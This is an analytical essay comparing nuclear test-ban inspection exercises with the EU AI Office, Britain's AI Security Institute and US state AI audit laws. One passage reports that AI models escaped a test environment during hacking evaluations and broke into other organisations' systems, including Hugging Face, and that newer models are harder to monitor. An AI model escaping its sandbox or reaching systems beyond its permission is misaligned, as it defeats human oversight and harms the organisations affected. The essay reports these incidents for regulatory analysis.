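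The treaty allows up to 40 inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Because its founders expected inspections to be rare, the organisation will draw inspectors from a roster, as UNMOVIC did, rather than employ a standing force like the OPCW's. But it can't be sure that an employer will release a seismologist at a day's notice, or that she still remembers how to use the equipment.

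Inspectors have to hurry partly because the physical evidence fades. An underground explosion leaves a cavity that settles and collapses, causing small aftershocks that soon die away. It also produces radioactive gases that may seep up through cracks in the rock. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, and argon-37 every 35 days. If inspectors start work 14 days after an explosion, about 16% of the xenon-133 is left. After 25 days, less than 4% is left, but about 60% of the argon-37 remains. A host country may therefore destroy some of the best evidence just by delaying a team for two or three weeks.

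Inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods. They fly over the area, photograph it, measure radiation and set out seismic sensors to catch aftershocks. Within 25 days of the council's approval, they must send it a progress report. If the inspection continues, they can look underground with radar, map small changes in gravity and magnetism, and eventually drill. The inspection can last 60 days and may be extended by 70. The host country can use managed access, which British officials had worked out for chemical inspections, and may close off sites of up to four square kilometres. Like the American missile inspectors of 1988, the team reports what it found and leaves governments to decide whether anyone broke the treaty.

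### Invented countries and invented evidence

The commission rehearses inspections using imaginary states. One state accuses another of a nuclear test and asks for an inspection. A team of experts plays the accused government, which denies the accusation and uses every right the treaty gives it to keep inspectors away from places it does not want them to see. Governments nominate most of the people who play the inspectors. The commission calls these people surrogate inspectors because nobody can be an actual inspector until the treaty takes effect.

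Only a control team knows what supposedly happened. Its members follow the inspectors and supply the evidence that a real nuclear explosion would have left. In Jordan they set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals, and added radioactive gases to some of the samples before the laboratory analysed them. They also interrupt with prepared events called injects, such as a crowd of reporters confronting the team. Between injects the players make their own decisions and deal with the consequences. Evaluators watch without taking part and report to the member states afterwards.

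The evaluators are not entirely independent. In Kazakhstan, the commission's own staff evaluated the exercise alongside ten outside experts. Few people understand these inspections, so the same experts serve in different roles. John Walker, a British expert, led the team playing the host government in 2008 and later helped plan how to evaluate the Jordan exercise. Such evaluators bring experience, but people who have spent years building a system may be slow to notice that part of it is unnecessary.

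### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first large exercise took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests. Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* describes the exercise, in which the imaginary state of Arcania blamed an earthquake for a seismic shock near its old test site and its neighbour Fiducia asked for an inspection. Forty inspectors from 22 countries searched an area of 25 by 40 kilometres, using 10 of the treaty's 17 techniques. The commission spent about $6 million and brought in 50 tons of equipment, and the European Union and eight states also helped.

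Some of the most useful findings were about logistics. The base was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town. Impurities in the local diesel repeatedly shut down the modern computer-controlled generators, cutting off the camp's electricity, while the Kazakhs' own rugged generators kept running. Wind, rain and cold delayed the first flight over the area by a few days. The scientific instruments generally did better. The seismic sensors detected small explosions, equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area.

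The exercise also broke a deadlock over procedures, at least temporarily. Working Group B had been drafting a manual for inspectors and hosts, and by 2005 the draft had grown to 766 pages full of unresolved disputes. For the exercise, the states agreed on a 174-page test manual, although several insisted that this did not commit them on the real one. Using it in the field exposed gaps. The players argued heatedly about whether the host could comment on the inspectors' progress report before it went to Vienna. It was also unclear whether inspectors who accidentally recorded something outside their mandate had to delete the whole data set or only the extra part. In a real inspection, a host could use questions like these as an excuse to end the visit.

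From the start, the inspectors wanted to enter an area that Arcania had closed, supposedly because of unexploded shells. In mid-September the hosts opened it but declared a two-by-two-kilometre restricted site inside it and limited where the inspectors could go around that site. Wang Jun, the inspectors' leader, accepted the restricted site but argued that the hosts had no right to control movement outside it. Walker told him to take it or leave it, and Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day. That evening he talked to the person playing the organisation's director-general in Vienna. He then proposed that the inspectors fly over the restricted site with radiation detectors, and Walker agreed.

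The compromise gave the inspectors a measurement from inside an area they could not enter, while keeping them far enough away to protect whatever was there. In a real inspection, they might have needed a helicopter already equipped for such a flight and hosts willing to let it take off. Still, the dispute ended within a day, whereas the Americans and Soviets at Votkinsk had needed most of a month to settle theirs over an X-ray machine.

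Arcania turned out to be hiding preparations for a nuclear test, which an earthquake had interrupted. The treaty bans explosions but not preparations, so the inspectors had spent three weeks looking for a violation that had not happened. Wang called the scenario "very dubious" because his team had instructions to look for signs of an explosion. He added that most nuclear powers keep their old test sites in working order, so inspectors might see a similar trailer and borehole where nobody was planning a test. Walker replied that there might well be nothing to find in a real inspection, but a team would still have to investigate every suspicious feature thoroughly.

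Walker's argument was stronger, because a team that finds a bomb in every exercise learns to expect one, much as UNSCOM's inspectors had come to expect hidden weapons.

Wang said his team would have found any relevant radioactive material in the area. The exercise did not justify that confidence, because the Kazakh hosts had not allowed anyone to take soil samples or analyse air samples, so the controllers made up the results. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a poster by Summers and Bramnik, two of the commission's planners, lists xenon measurement as untested in 2008 and argon measurement as only a demonstration. These gases are the evidence most likely to settle whether an underground explosion was nuclear.

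### Rehearsing one stage at a time

After the Kazakhstan exercise, the commission practised the stages of an inspection separately before combining them again. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) reports smaller exercises and tests from 2009 onwards in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan. In April 2012 staff rehearsed the launch, from the request to the team's departure. In September more than 90 people with 65 tonnes of equipment rehearsed the arrival, the base set-up and the final report. A third exercise, planned for May and June 2013, covered the search itself. This schedule left about 18 months to correct faults before the next big exercise.

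*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) records what participants thought had gone wrong in 2012. The equipment database was not fully working in April, so staff had serious trouble listing what the team would take. They had fixed this by September. They also found that a roster of names and telephone numbers was not enough. Someone had to check constantly who was available, keep the details needed for visas, and have contracts ready before a request arrived. A planner would probably think of each of these eventually, but omissions are easier to notice when 40 people are due to travel.

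Malcolm Coxhead, who was leading the work on the manual in 2008, played the host's chief representative in September 2012. He used the inspectors' polite remarks about his side's cooperation for political advantage, and the two sides later quarrelled over how to describe that cooperation in the report. He recommended that inspectors make such comments clear and defensible. The American team at Rechitsa had avoided this problem by reporting little except numbers.

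### Jordan, 2014

The second large exercise ran near the Dead Sea from 3 November to 9 December 2014. Mackby, who watched it as a technical observer, describes it in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015). The inspectors had 150 tonnes of equipment, three times as much as in Kazakhstan, and used 15 of the 17 techniques, leaving out only drilling and a seismic method. Mackby puts the cost at $10 million for the commission and another $10 million in contributions from the European Union and ten countries. Kimball, writing during the exercise, estimated $10.3 million including contributions.

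In the scenario, the network recorded a shock in the state of Maridia on 28 October and then detected xenon-133. Maridia blamed an earthquake and a factory that made medical isotopes. The inspectors searched from helicopters and on the ground for fresh landslides, scraped earth and roads that led nowhere. By 20 November they had marked 29 areas of interest. They soon eliminated several in the south and concentrated on two, an old quarry and a hillside with a locked door.

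The hosts tried to slow the inspectors down. They declared part of the quarry off limits and said permission to bring in heavy probing machines would normally take three weeks. When the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand, they demanded an explanation and hinted that he might have to leave. But the machines arrived on 26 November, only a few days late. The inspectors made holes in the quarry floor, drew air out of the ground overnight and took it to their portable laboratory, where they found argon-37 and two kinds of xenon.

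Maridia offered explanations for most of these findings. Limestone can produce argon-37 naturally, and Maridia said the iodine found in the quarry came from a groundwater study. The xenon was much harder to explain, and experts at the exercise privately thought the findings pointed to a nuclear explosion. On 6 December the inspectors and Maridia signed a statement of the preliminary findings, which left governments to decide whether an explosion had taken place.

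Finding the right quarry was an achievement, since only the controllers knew where it was. But some inspectors missed obvious clues, and the team took too few samples and underestimated how long it would take to reach some places. A camera failed on an early flight, as did some of the radiation detectors. Experts told Mackby that staff should probably have operated or tested the equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna. Such failures are a particular danger for an inspectorate with no real inspections to carry out, because its instruments spend most of their time in storage.

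On 18 November, before the result was known, Lassina Zerbo, then the head of the commission, said that the exercise and the detection of North Korea's tests proved that the organisation was ready to detect any type of nuclear explosion. The probing machines reached the quarry eight days later. Even then, one successful search for one kind of explosion could not have proved that the organisation was ready to detect every kind.

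### Namibia, 2026

The third large exercise came twelve years after the second. In 2024 the commission held another preparatory exercise in Hungary, with nearly 100 tonnes of equipment and more than 130 participants, including 40 surrogate inspectors, according to Scoop. Sri Lanka was going to host the third large exercise but withdrew, and Namibia took its place. A change of host matters because the designers have to fit the scenario to the terrain. The scenario team was due to visit Namibia in October 2025 to choose the sites, a year before the inspectors arrived.

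The exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the coastal Erongo region and was based in the town of Swakopmund. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. Floyd told Chernenko that the participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Under the provisional plan, about a third were to be the commission's own staff and a quarter were to come from North America and Western Europe. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres.

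The scenario again involved a suspected nuclear test. An international group of experts wrote it and placed physical evidence around the desert, without using any nuclear material. Some participants played the inspected state, and others played the states that had requested the inspection. The commission wanted to measure its progress since the Jordan exercise and check that it could still do what it had done there.

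Reports from October and November, such as Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026), describe the organisers' aims but not how well the inspectors did. After the exercise in Jordan, the commission scheduled review workshops for the following spring and summer and a plan of action for the end of that year. If it keeps to a similar timetable, a serious assessment of the Namibia exercise will not appear before 2027.

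### How far an exercise resembles an inspection

de Silva (2025), in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, argues that some artificiality is unavoidable but that organisers have to control it carefully. They choose the location, make arrangements long in advance and are flexible about the treaty's limit on the number of inspectors. Their injects keep the story moving but also change what the team pays attention to.

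The exercises have shown that a team can work once it has arrived, but they provide much weaker evidence that 40 people and their equipment could get there in time. Mackby writes that all 150 tonnes of equipment left Vienna for Jordan within the six days that the treaty allows. But Sweeney had explained two years earlier that staff would have to select the inspectors, call them up and move the equipment in advance, and could only simulate the deadline. In Namibia, some of the equipment came by sea, which would be far too slow in a real inspection.

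Shortened timetables have a more mixed effect. A real inspection could last 130 days, but the exercise in Kazakhstan lasted 23 and the one in Jordan 30. Inspectors complained, reasonably, that they had too little time to search such a large area, so in that respect the exercises were harder than a real inspection. But a short exercise does not show whether a team can keep working for four months or whether replacements can take over smoothly. It also shortens the delays a real team would face. The Jordan team moved on to more intrusive methods after ten days of searching, although the treaty allows up to 25 for the first stage. The controllers also decided how much gas the team would find.

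The fictional host government in an exercise has to let the inspectors try most of their techniques before the exercise ends, whereas a real government hiding a test would have every reason to hold out. The inspectors also know that the organizers would not ship 150 tonnes of equipment to a desert without putting something there for them to find. No team has ever rehearsed drilling into a suspected explosion site, which would provide the most conclusive proof, because a single hole costs several million dollars. Drilling was still only a concept in the plans for Namibia.

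The organisers know that exercises have these limits. Coxhead answered in 2008 that "we can't let one off for real". Participants in the 2012 workshop suggested testing visas, call-ups and transport in separate, smaller exercises. Floyd argues that nobody can foresee everything on paper, and the generators in Kazakhstan support his argument. The faults that exercises expose are usually real, since a generator that fails on local diesel in a rehearsal would also fail in an inspection. A successful exercise is weaker evidence, because it may depend on help that a real team would not have. The commission can therefore rely on its exercises to show what needs repair, but should be more careful about using them to claim that it is ready.

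### Keeping skills and support alive

Walker expected another large exercise about four years after Kazakhstan. The next one, in Jordan, came after six years, and the one in Namibia came twelve years after that. An inspector aged 50 in Jordan would have been 62 in Namibia. Participants in the 2012 workshop warned that skills can fade without regular testing, and smaller exercises and courses can only partly prevent this. Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper* summarises a study in which four young researchers compared the Kazakhstan and Jordan exercises and concluded that regular, realistic exercises remain essential.

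Inspectors can also lose access to equipment between exercises. In Jordan they had the world's only portable laboratory for analysing argon, but they relied on support from signatory states for this work. Summers and Bramnik's list for Namibia describes argon analysis as available off site, with a field version still in development. Twelve years after inspectors had used the technique in Jordan, the commission apparently could not count on having it in the field. Borrowing instruments is a sensible way to try them out, but an inspectorate that may get a request at any time needs to own them or have a firm agreement with the lender.

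Political support has been just as uneven. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped taking part in the commission's work on inspections and withheld money for it, so the United States, which has some of the most experience of nuclear testing, sent nobody to the exercise in Kazakhstan. By 2014 it was contributing fully again, and experts from its weapons laboratories helped write the scenario for that year's exercise and run it. The commission survived the boycott partly because other governments kept paying and lent equipment. Losing American money would have done more harm if the commission had employed a large permanent inspectorate.

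The exercises also serve as diplomacy. All five states that had signed but not ratified the treaty, including Iran and Israel, took part in the exercise in Jordan, and the commission chose Israel for one of the review workshops. An Iranian observer said he was amazed at how mature the inspection system had become. Experts from governments that distrust each other spent weeks working in the same tents, which may be useful even if the treaty never takes effect.

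However, the exercises have done little to win ratifications. In 2008 Tibor Tóth, then head of the commission, hoped that the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needed to take effect would join one by one after seeing that inspections could work. The number fell to eight by 2014 and returned to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification. Better inspections are unlikely to change these governments' reasons for staying out.

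The United States accuses China of testing nuclear weapons in secret, and China denies it. The inspectors have been rehearsing for this kind of dispute. If any explosions were small enough, the monitoring network might not have detected them. An inspection might help settle the dispute, but nobody can request one because neither government has ratified the treaty.

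## The EU AI Office and the AI safety institutes: state evaluators before enforcement

The European Union's AI Office had two years' notice of when its enforcement powers would begin, while the test ban's planners have never known when their inspectors' powers would begin. The Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

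Britain, by contrast, set up what is now called the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The institute had money and freedom to hire but no power to demand anything from developers. By the time the AI Office could demand access to a model, the institute had been testing models at developers' invitation for about two years.

### A year of duties without penalties

From August 2025, developers had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. For the first year, the AI Office could ask companies about these duties but could not punish them for refusing to answer. Mätzler, a lawyer whose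 firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies had a year to prepare their paperwork before anyone could fine them for mistakes. When the year ended, more than 30 companies had still not published detailed summaries of their training data. Similarly, many states sent late or incomplete declarations to the chemical weapons inspectors in 1997.

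The EU kept to its date for general-purpose models but delayed other rules. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators cited late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Six days before the AI Office's powers began, the amendments also gave it more to supervise, including AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

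### Hiring in Brussels

In autumn 2025 the AI Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had attracted some strong specialists, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. But it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published twenty months after that deadline, names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

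Pay was one obstacle to hiring technical staff for the AI Office. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. The Commission also hires only EU citizens and tries informally to balance 27 nationalities. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. UNMOVIC had also recruited widely for credibility, but it could hire from any country. The AI Office's rules excluded most of the Americans and Britons who had done this kind of work.

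By August 2026 the office had about 145 staff, an official told Dagens PS (*EU blir världens AI-polis*). It had hoped to have 160 by the end of 2025. Estimates of how many worked on the most advanced models vary slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

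Almost everyone outside the Commission who has suggested a number thinks this is far too few. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These critics want stricter enforcement, so they have a reason to propose high numbers. A timed trial, like the one at the Akzo plant in 1989, would be more persuasive than their estimates.

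### A code, a panel and outside contractors

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, so the office needed a more detailed standard to check companies against. It spent much of its first year working on one, the Code of Practice, with developers and other interested groups. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the Code, or by other means. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta had refused. The Commission promised to place more trust in companies that signed and to ask the others for more information.

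Drafting the Code gave officials practice in discussing safety with the companies they would later supervise. But the Code is mainly about how developers should manage risks, and an evaluator also needs rules of procedure. The Act requires the Commission to set these rules, for both evaluations and fine proceedings, in secondary legislation. Someone has to decide how soon a company must provide access, what outside experts may keep and who sees the draft findings. Players in the test ban exercise in Kazakhstan argued over similar questions even though nothing was at stake, and a company facing a fine of several billion euros would argue much harder.

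The office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to provide expertise it cannot employ. These experts can warn the office about systemic risks, and the office can appoint them to carry out evaluations, which makes them rather like the test ban's inspector roster. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The panel first met only around the time the office's powers began, so its members had almost no time to rehearse together.

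The office also sought outside contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, puts the value of the contracts at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff and may bring skills the office lacks, but the office still needs staff who can judge their work.

### From a letter to a recall

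The Commission has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how officials would normally move from one to the next.

The AI Office starts by requesting information, such as technical documentation or a report on how a company tested its model. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply, and the deadline. If the answers are insufficient or the scientific panel issues an alert, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Before requesting access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. It can request access through an API (an interface that lets outside software send queries to the model) or other technical means, and it can also ask for source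 code.

If officials find a violation or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to correct it. In an extreme case, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding instead of taking the case further. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

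If a developer reports that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, officials can ask for the test records, which are in effect the company's declaration. To check the records, evaluators would have to repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model that customers use. Otherwise, they might approve one model while the company sold another. They would also want a copy without its safety filters, because a refusal from a filtered model shows little about what it could do if someone got round the filters. They would need somewhere secure to run the tests, and in mid-September 2026, six weeks after its powers began, the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

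### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they kept the models secure, used outside evaluators and monitored the models after release. It sent the other set to the companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

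It is not entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but also explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Virkkunen had told the Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August. The advanced developers replied, so the Commission has not yet had to deal with a refusal.

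By then the office had a more urgent problem. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

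Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent the two companies more specific questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

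Companies must report such incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the reports were incomplete and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. More inspectors would not solve that problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

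### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think this protects a company whose model escapes during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official read the Act differently. He said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

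The lawyers' reading seems closer to the wording of the exemption, which depends on when the testing takes place. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since the Act is meant to guard against loss of control and this case is the clearest example so far. The answer may also differ between the two OpenAI models. Stan reports that one was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would find it harder to rely on an exemption for models not yet on the market.

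The AI Office could have discovered this problem before August by running a tabletop exercise, in which officials and lawyers talk through an invented case, such as a model that escapes during a test and damages a European company. They would have had to decide within an hour or so which article of the Act applied. The Commission could then have published its interpretation a year in advance, when no company had a case to defend.

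### Britain's institute without powers

The British institute grew much faster than the AI Office. Transformer reported that it had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It could pay above normal civil service rates and, for many technical jobs, hire people of almost any nationality. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. A later British Budget gave it another £120 million, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

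The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, which has well over 100 responsibilities, many of them legal or administrative, while many of the institute's staff can spend all their time on advanced models. Even so, the institute had 90 technical specialists, more than twice as many people as the AI Office's entire AI safety unit had a year later.

The UK AI Safety Institute got access to models by persuading companies that its tests were useful to them. Its staff had expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, where governments have knowledge that companies lack. Developers could also tell customers that a government had examined their models. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. The institute also released its testing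 software, Inspect, so that anyone could use it and check it for mistakes.

The British institute had far more practice than most inspectorates get before they have enforcement powers. It tested real models before their public release, whereas inspectors for the nuclear test ban have had to rehearse with invented evidence. The institute learned how long a test takes, what kind of access it needs and how often its own software fails. Outsiders can also judge its work from its published reports.

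But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. It cannot demand a model, a document or more time, and it cannot stop a release or order a company to fix the problems it finds. A developer can withhold its most worrying model or offer access so late that the results make no difference. The institute may also hesitate to publish harsh findings if it thinks the company will refuse access next time. The AI Office does not have that problem because a company that refuses it access risks a fine.

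The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards standards and national security. It too has relied on voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no agreement for this because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. A new inspectorate could practise on such models from its first week, as chemical laboratories practised on prepared samples in the 1990s.

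### Joint tests between institutes

Government evaluators have also practised together in joint tests, which are the closest thing in AI to a mock inspection. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs these tests. According to Christoph, its members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on its performance in several languages and on whether it invented facts when summarising or answering questions about a text. In early 2025 Singapore led a larger exercise on whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. The participants, including the EU, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, among them Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They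 found that people still had to check the grades an AI model gave the answers. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks.

The exercises focused mainly on method, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. One may write clearer instructions, give the model better tools or let it work longer. The number of attempts also matters a great deal. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a break-in on each independent attempt, a team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%, while a team that allows five and counts any success will report 83%. Neither team has made a mistake, but a regulator with a 50% limit would pass the model on the first result and fail it on the second.

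If a company disputed a recall, its lawyers would look for differences like these. UNMOVIC's planners guarded against such disputes by splitting samples between laboratories. AI evaluators could have a second institute repeat any test whose result might lead to a penalty, and fix the number of attempts and the tools in advance.

The joint tests, though, gave the testers no practice in dealing with an inspected company. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all have published weights, so the testers did not have to ask a company for access. Nobody played a developer who supplied the wrong version, claimed that a document was a trade secret or challenged the findings. Britain's practice inspections at its own military sites were valuable largely because someone had real secrets to protect. A company that volunteered as host could give the AI Office similar practice, and would learn how to protect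 its own secrets.

### How ready the AI Office was

The Commission can make a reasonable case that it was ready. It used its powers within four weeks, even though August is the quietest month in Brussels. It had already opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies. It contacted the companies that had ignored their duties on training data without waiting for a scandal. Christoph had suggested such routine requests because companies learn to expect no attention before an accident if a regulator writes to them only after one. A slow start would not be unusual, since the Commission opened formal proceedings within months when it began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year.

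Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Critics think he was exaggerating. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises a New York Times investigation which found that shortages of staff and money had held back enforcement. In November, three research and advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to use all the powers in the Act, from evaluations to fines. They pointed out that the strictest duties rest on what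 developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission not to spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because they were in the headlines. The safety unit has about 40 people, so focusing on some risks leaves fewer staff for others. The requests about training data alone went to more than 30 companies, and staff have to read the replies. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, but each has far more specialists than the AI Office and can release a new model before officials have finished studying the last one.

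So far, the evidence supports the critics on evaluations and the Commission on requests for information. Forty people can write good questions and read the answers, and they seem to have done so promptly. But by late November 2026 the Commission had not announced any model evaluations under its new powers, findings of a violation or fines. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. That order is sensible, but it means the office has not yet tried the part of its job most like an inspection.

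Regnier's threat of a recall depends on the Commission being able to test models itself. If the Commission took a popular model off the market based on the developer's own documents, the developer would probably go to court and argue that officials had misunderstood them. The Commission would have a much stronger case if its own evaluators had found the fault and another institute had reproduced it. It could begin practising now, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, by working with a willing company or testing a model whose weights are public.

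## Independent AI auditors before audits become mandatory

The EU has a government office to check AI developers, while Illinois will rely on private auditors. From 1 January 2028, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires the largest developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California's nor New York's law on advanced models requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in summer 2026, giving auditors about a year and a half to prepare, roughly three times as long as the On-Site Inspection Agency had in 1988.

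But nobody is in charge of preparing the AI auditors. The American missile inspectors had Lajoie and UNMOVIC had Blix, and both men could choose staff, order training and decide when the inspectors were ready. The future AI auditors are separate nonprofits, research groups and consulting firms. Each has to decide whether to hire people for work that no law requires yet, and its likely customers are free to choose someone else.

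### What Illinois requires

An Illinois audit starts from a framework that each large developer must write and publish, describing how it manages the most serious risks from its models. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the dangers of models that a company uses only in-house.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the auditor must examine. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's internal controls and its compliance with all the act's obligations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that also examine the risks of the models themselves. DLA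 Piper's narrower reading is probably the safest because it relies on the act's wording.

A developer's framework might promise that staff will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and show the results to a safety committee before release. On the narrow reading, the auditor would check that staff ran the tests and that the committee saw the results in time. The auditor would not have to repeat the tests or judge their quality. A company could make its audits easier by promising less, although the list of required topics limits how much it could leave out.

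The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it can't have a financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. This access is important because an auditor who saw only the public versions would know little more than an outside reader.

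The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the developer must also publish a redacted report within that time, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the report. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company that the EU could fine 3% of its turnover. Such a company would probably worry more about a critical audit than about the state's fine.

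### California's rules for auditors

California began by regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems, neither of which requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a two-tier system, with compulsory registration for all auditors and a voluntary state credential.

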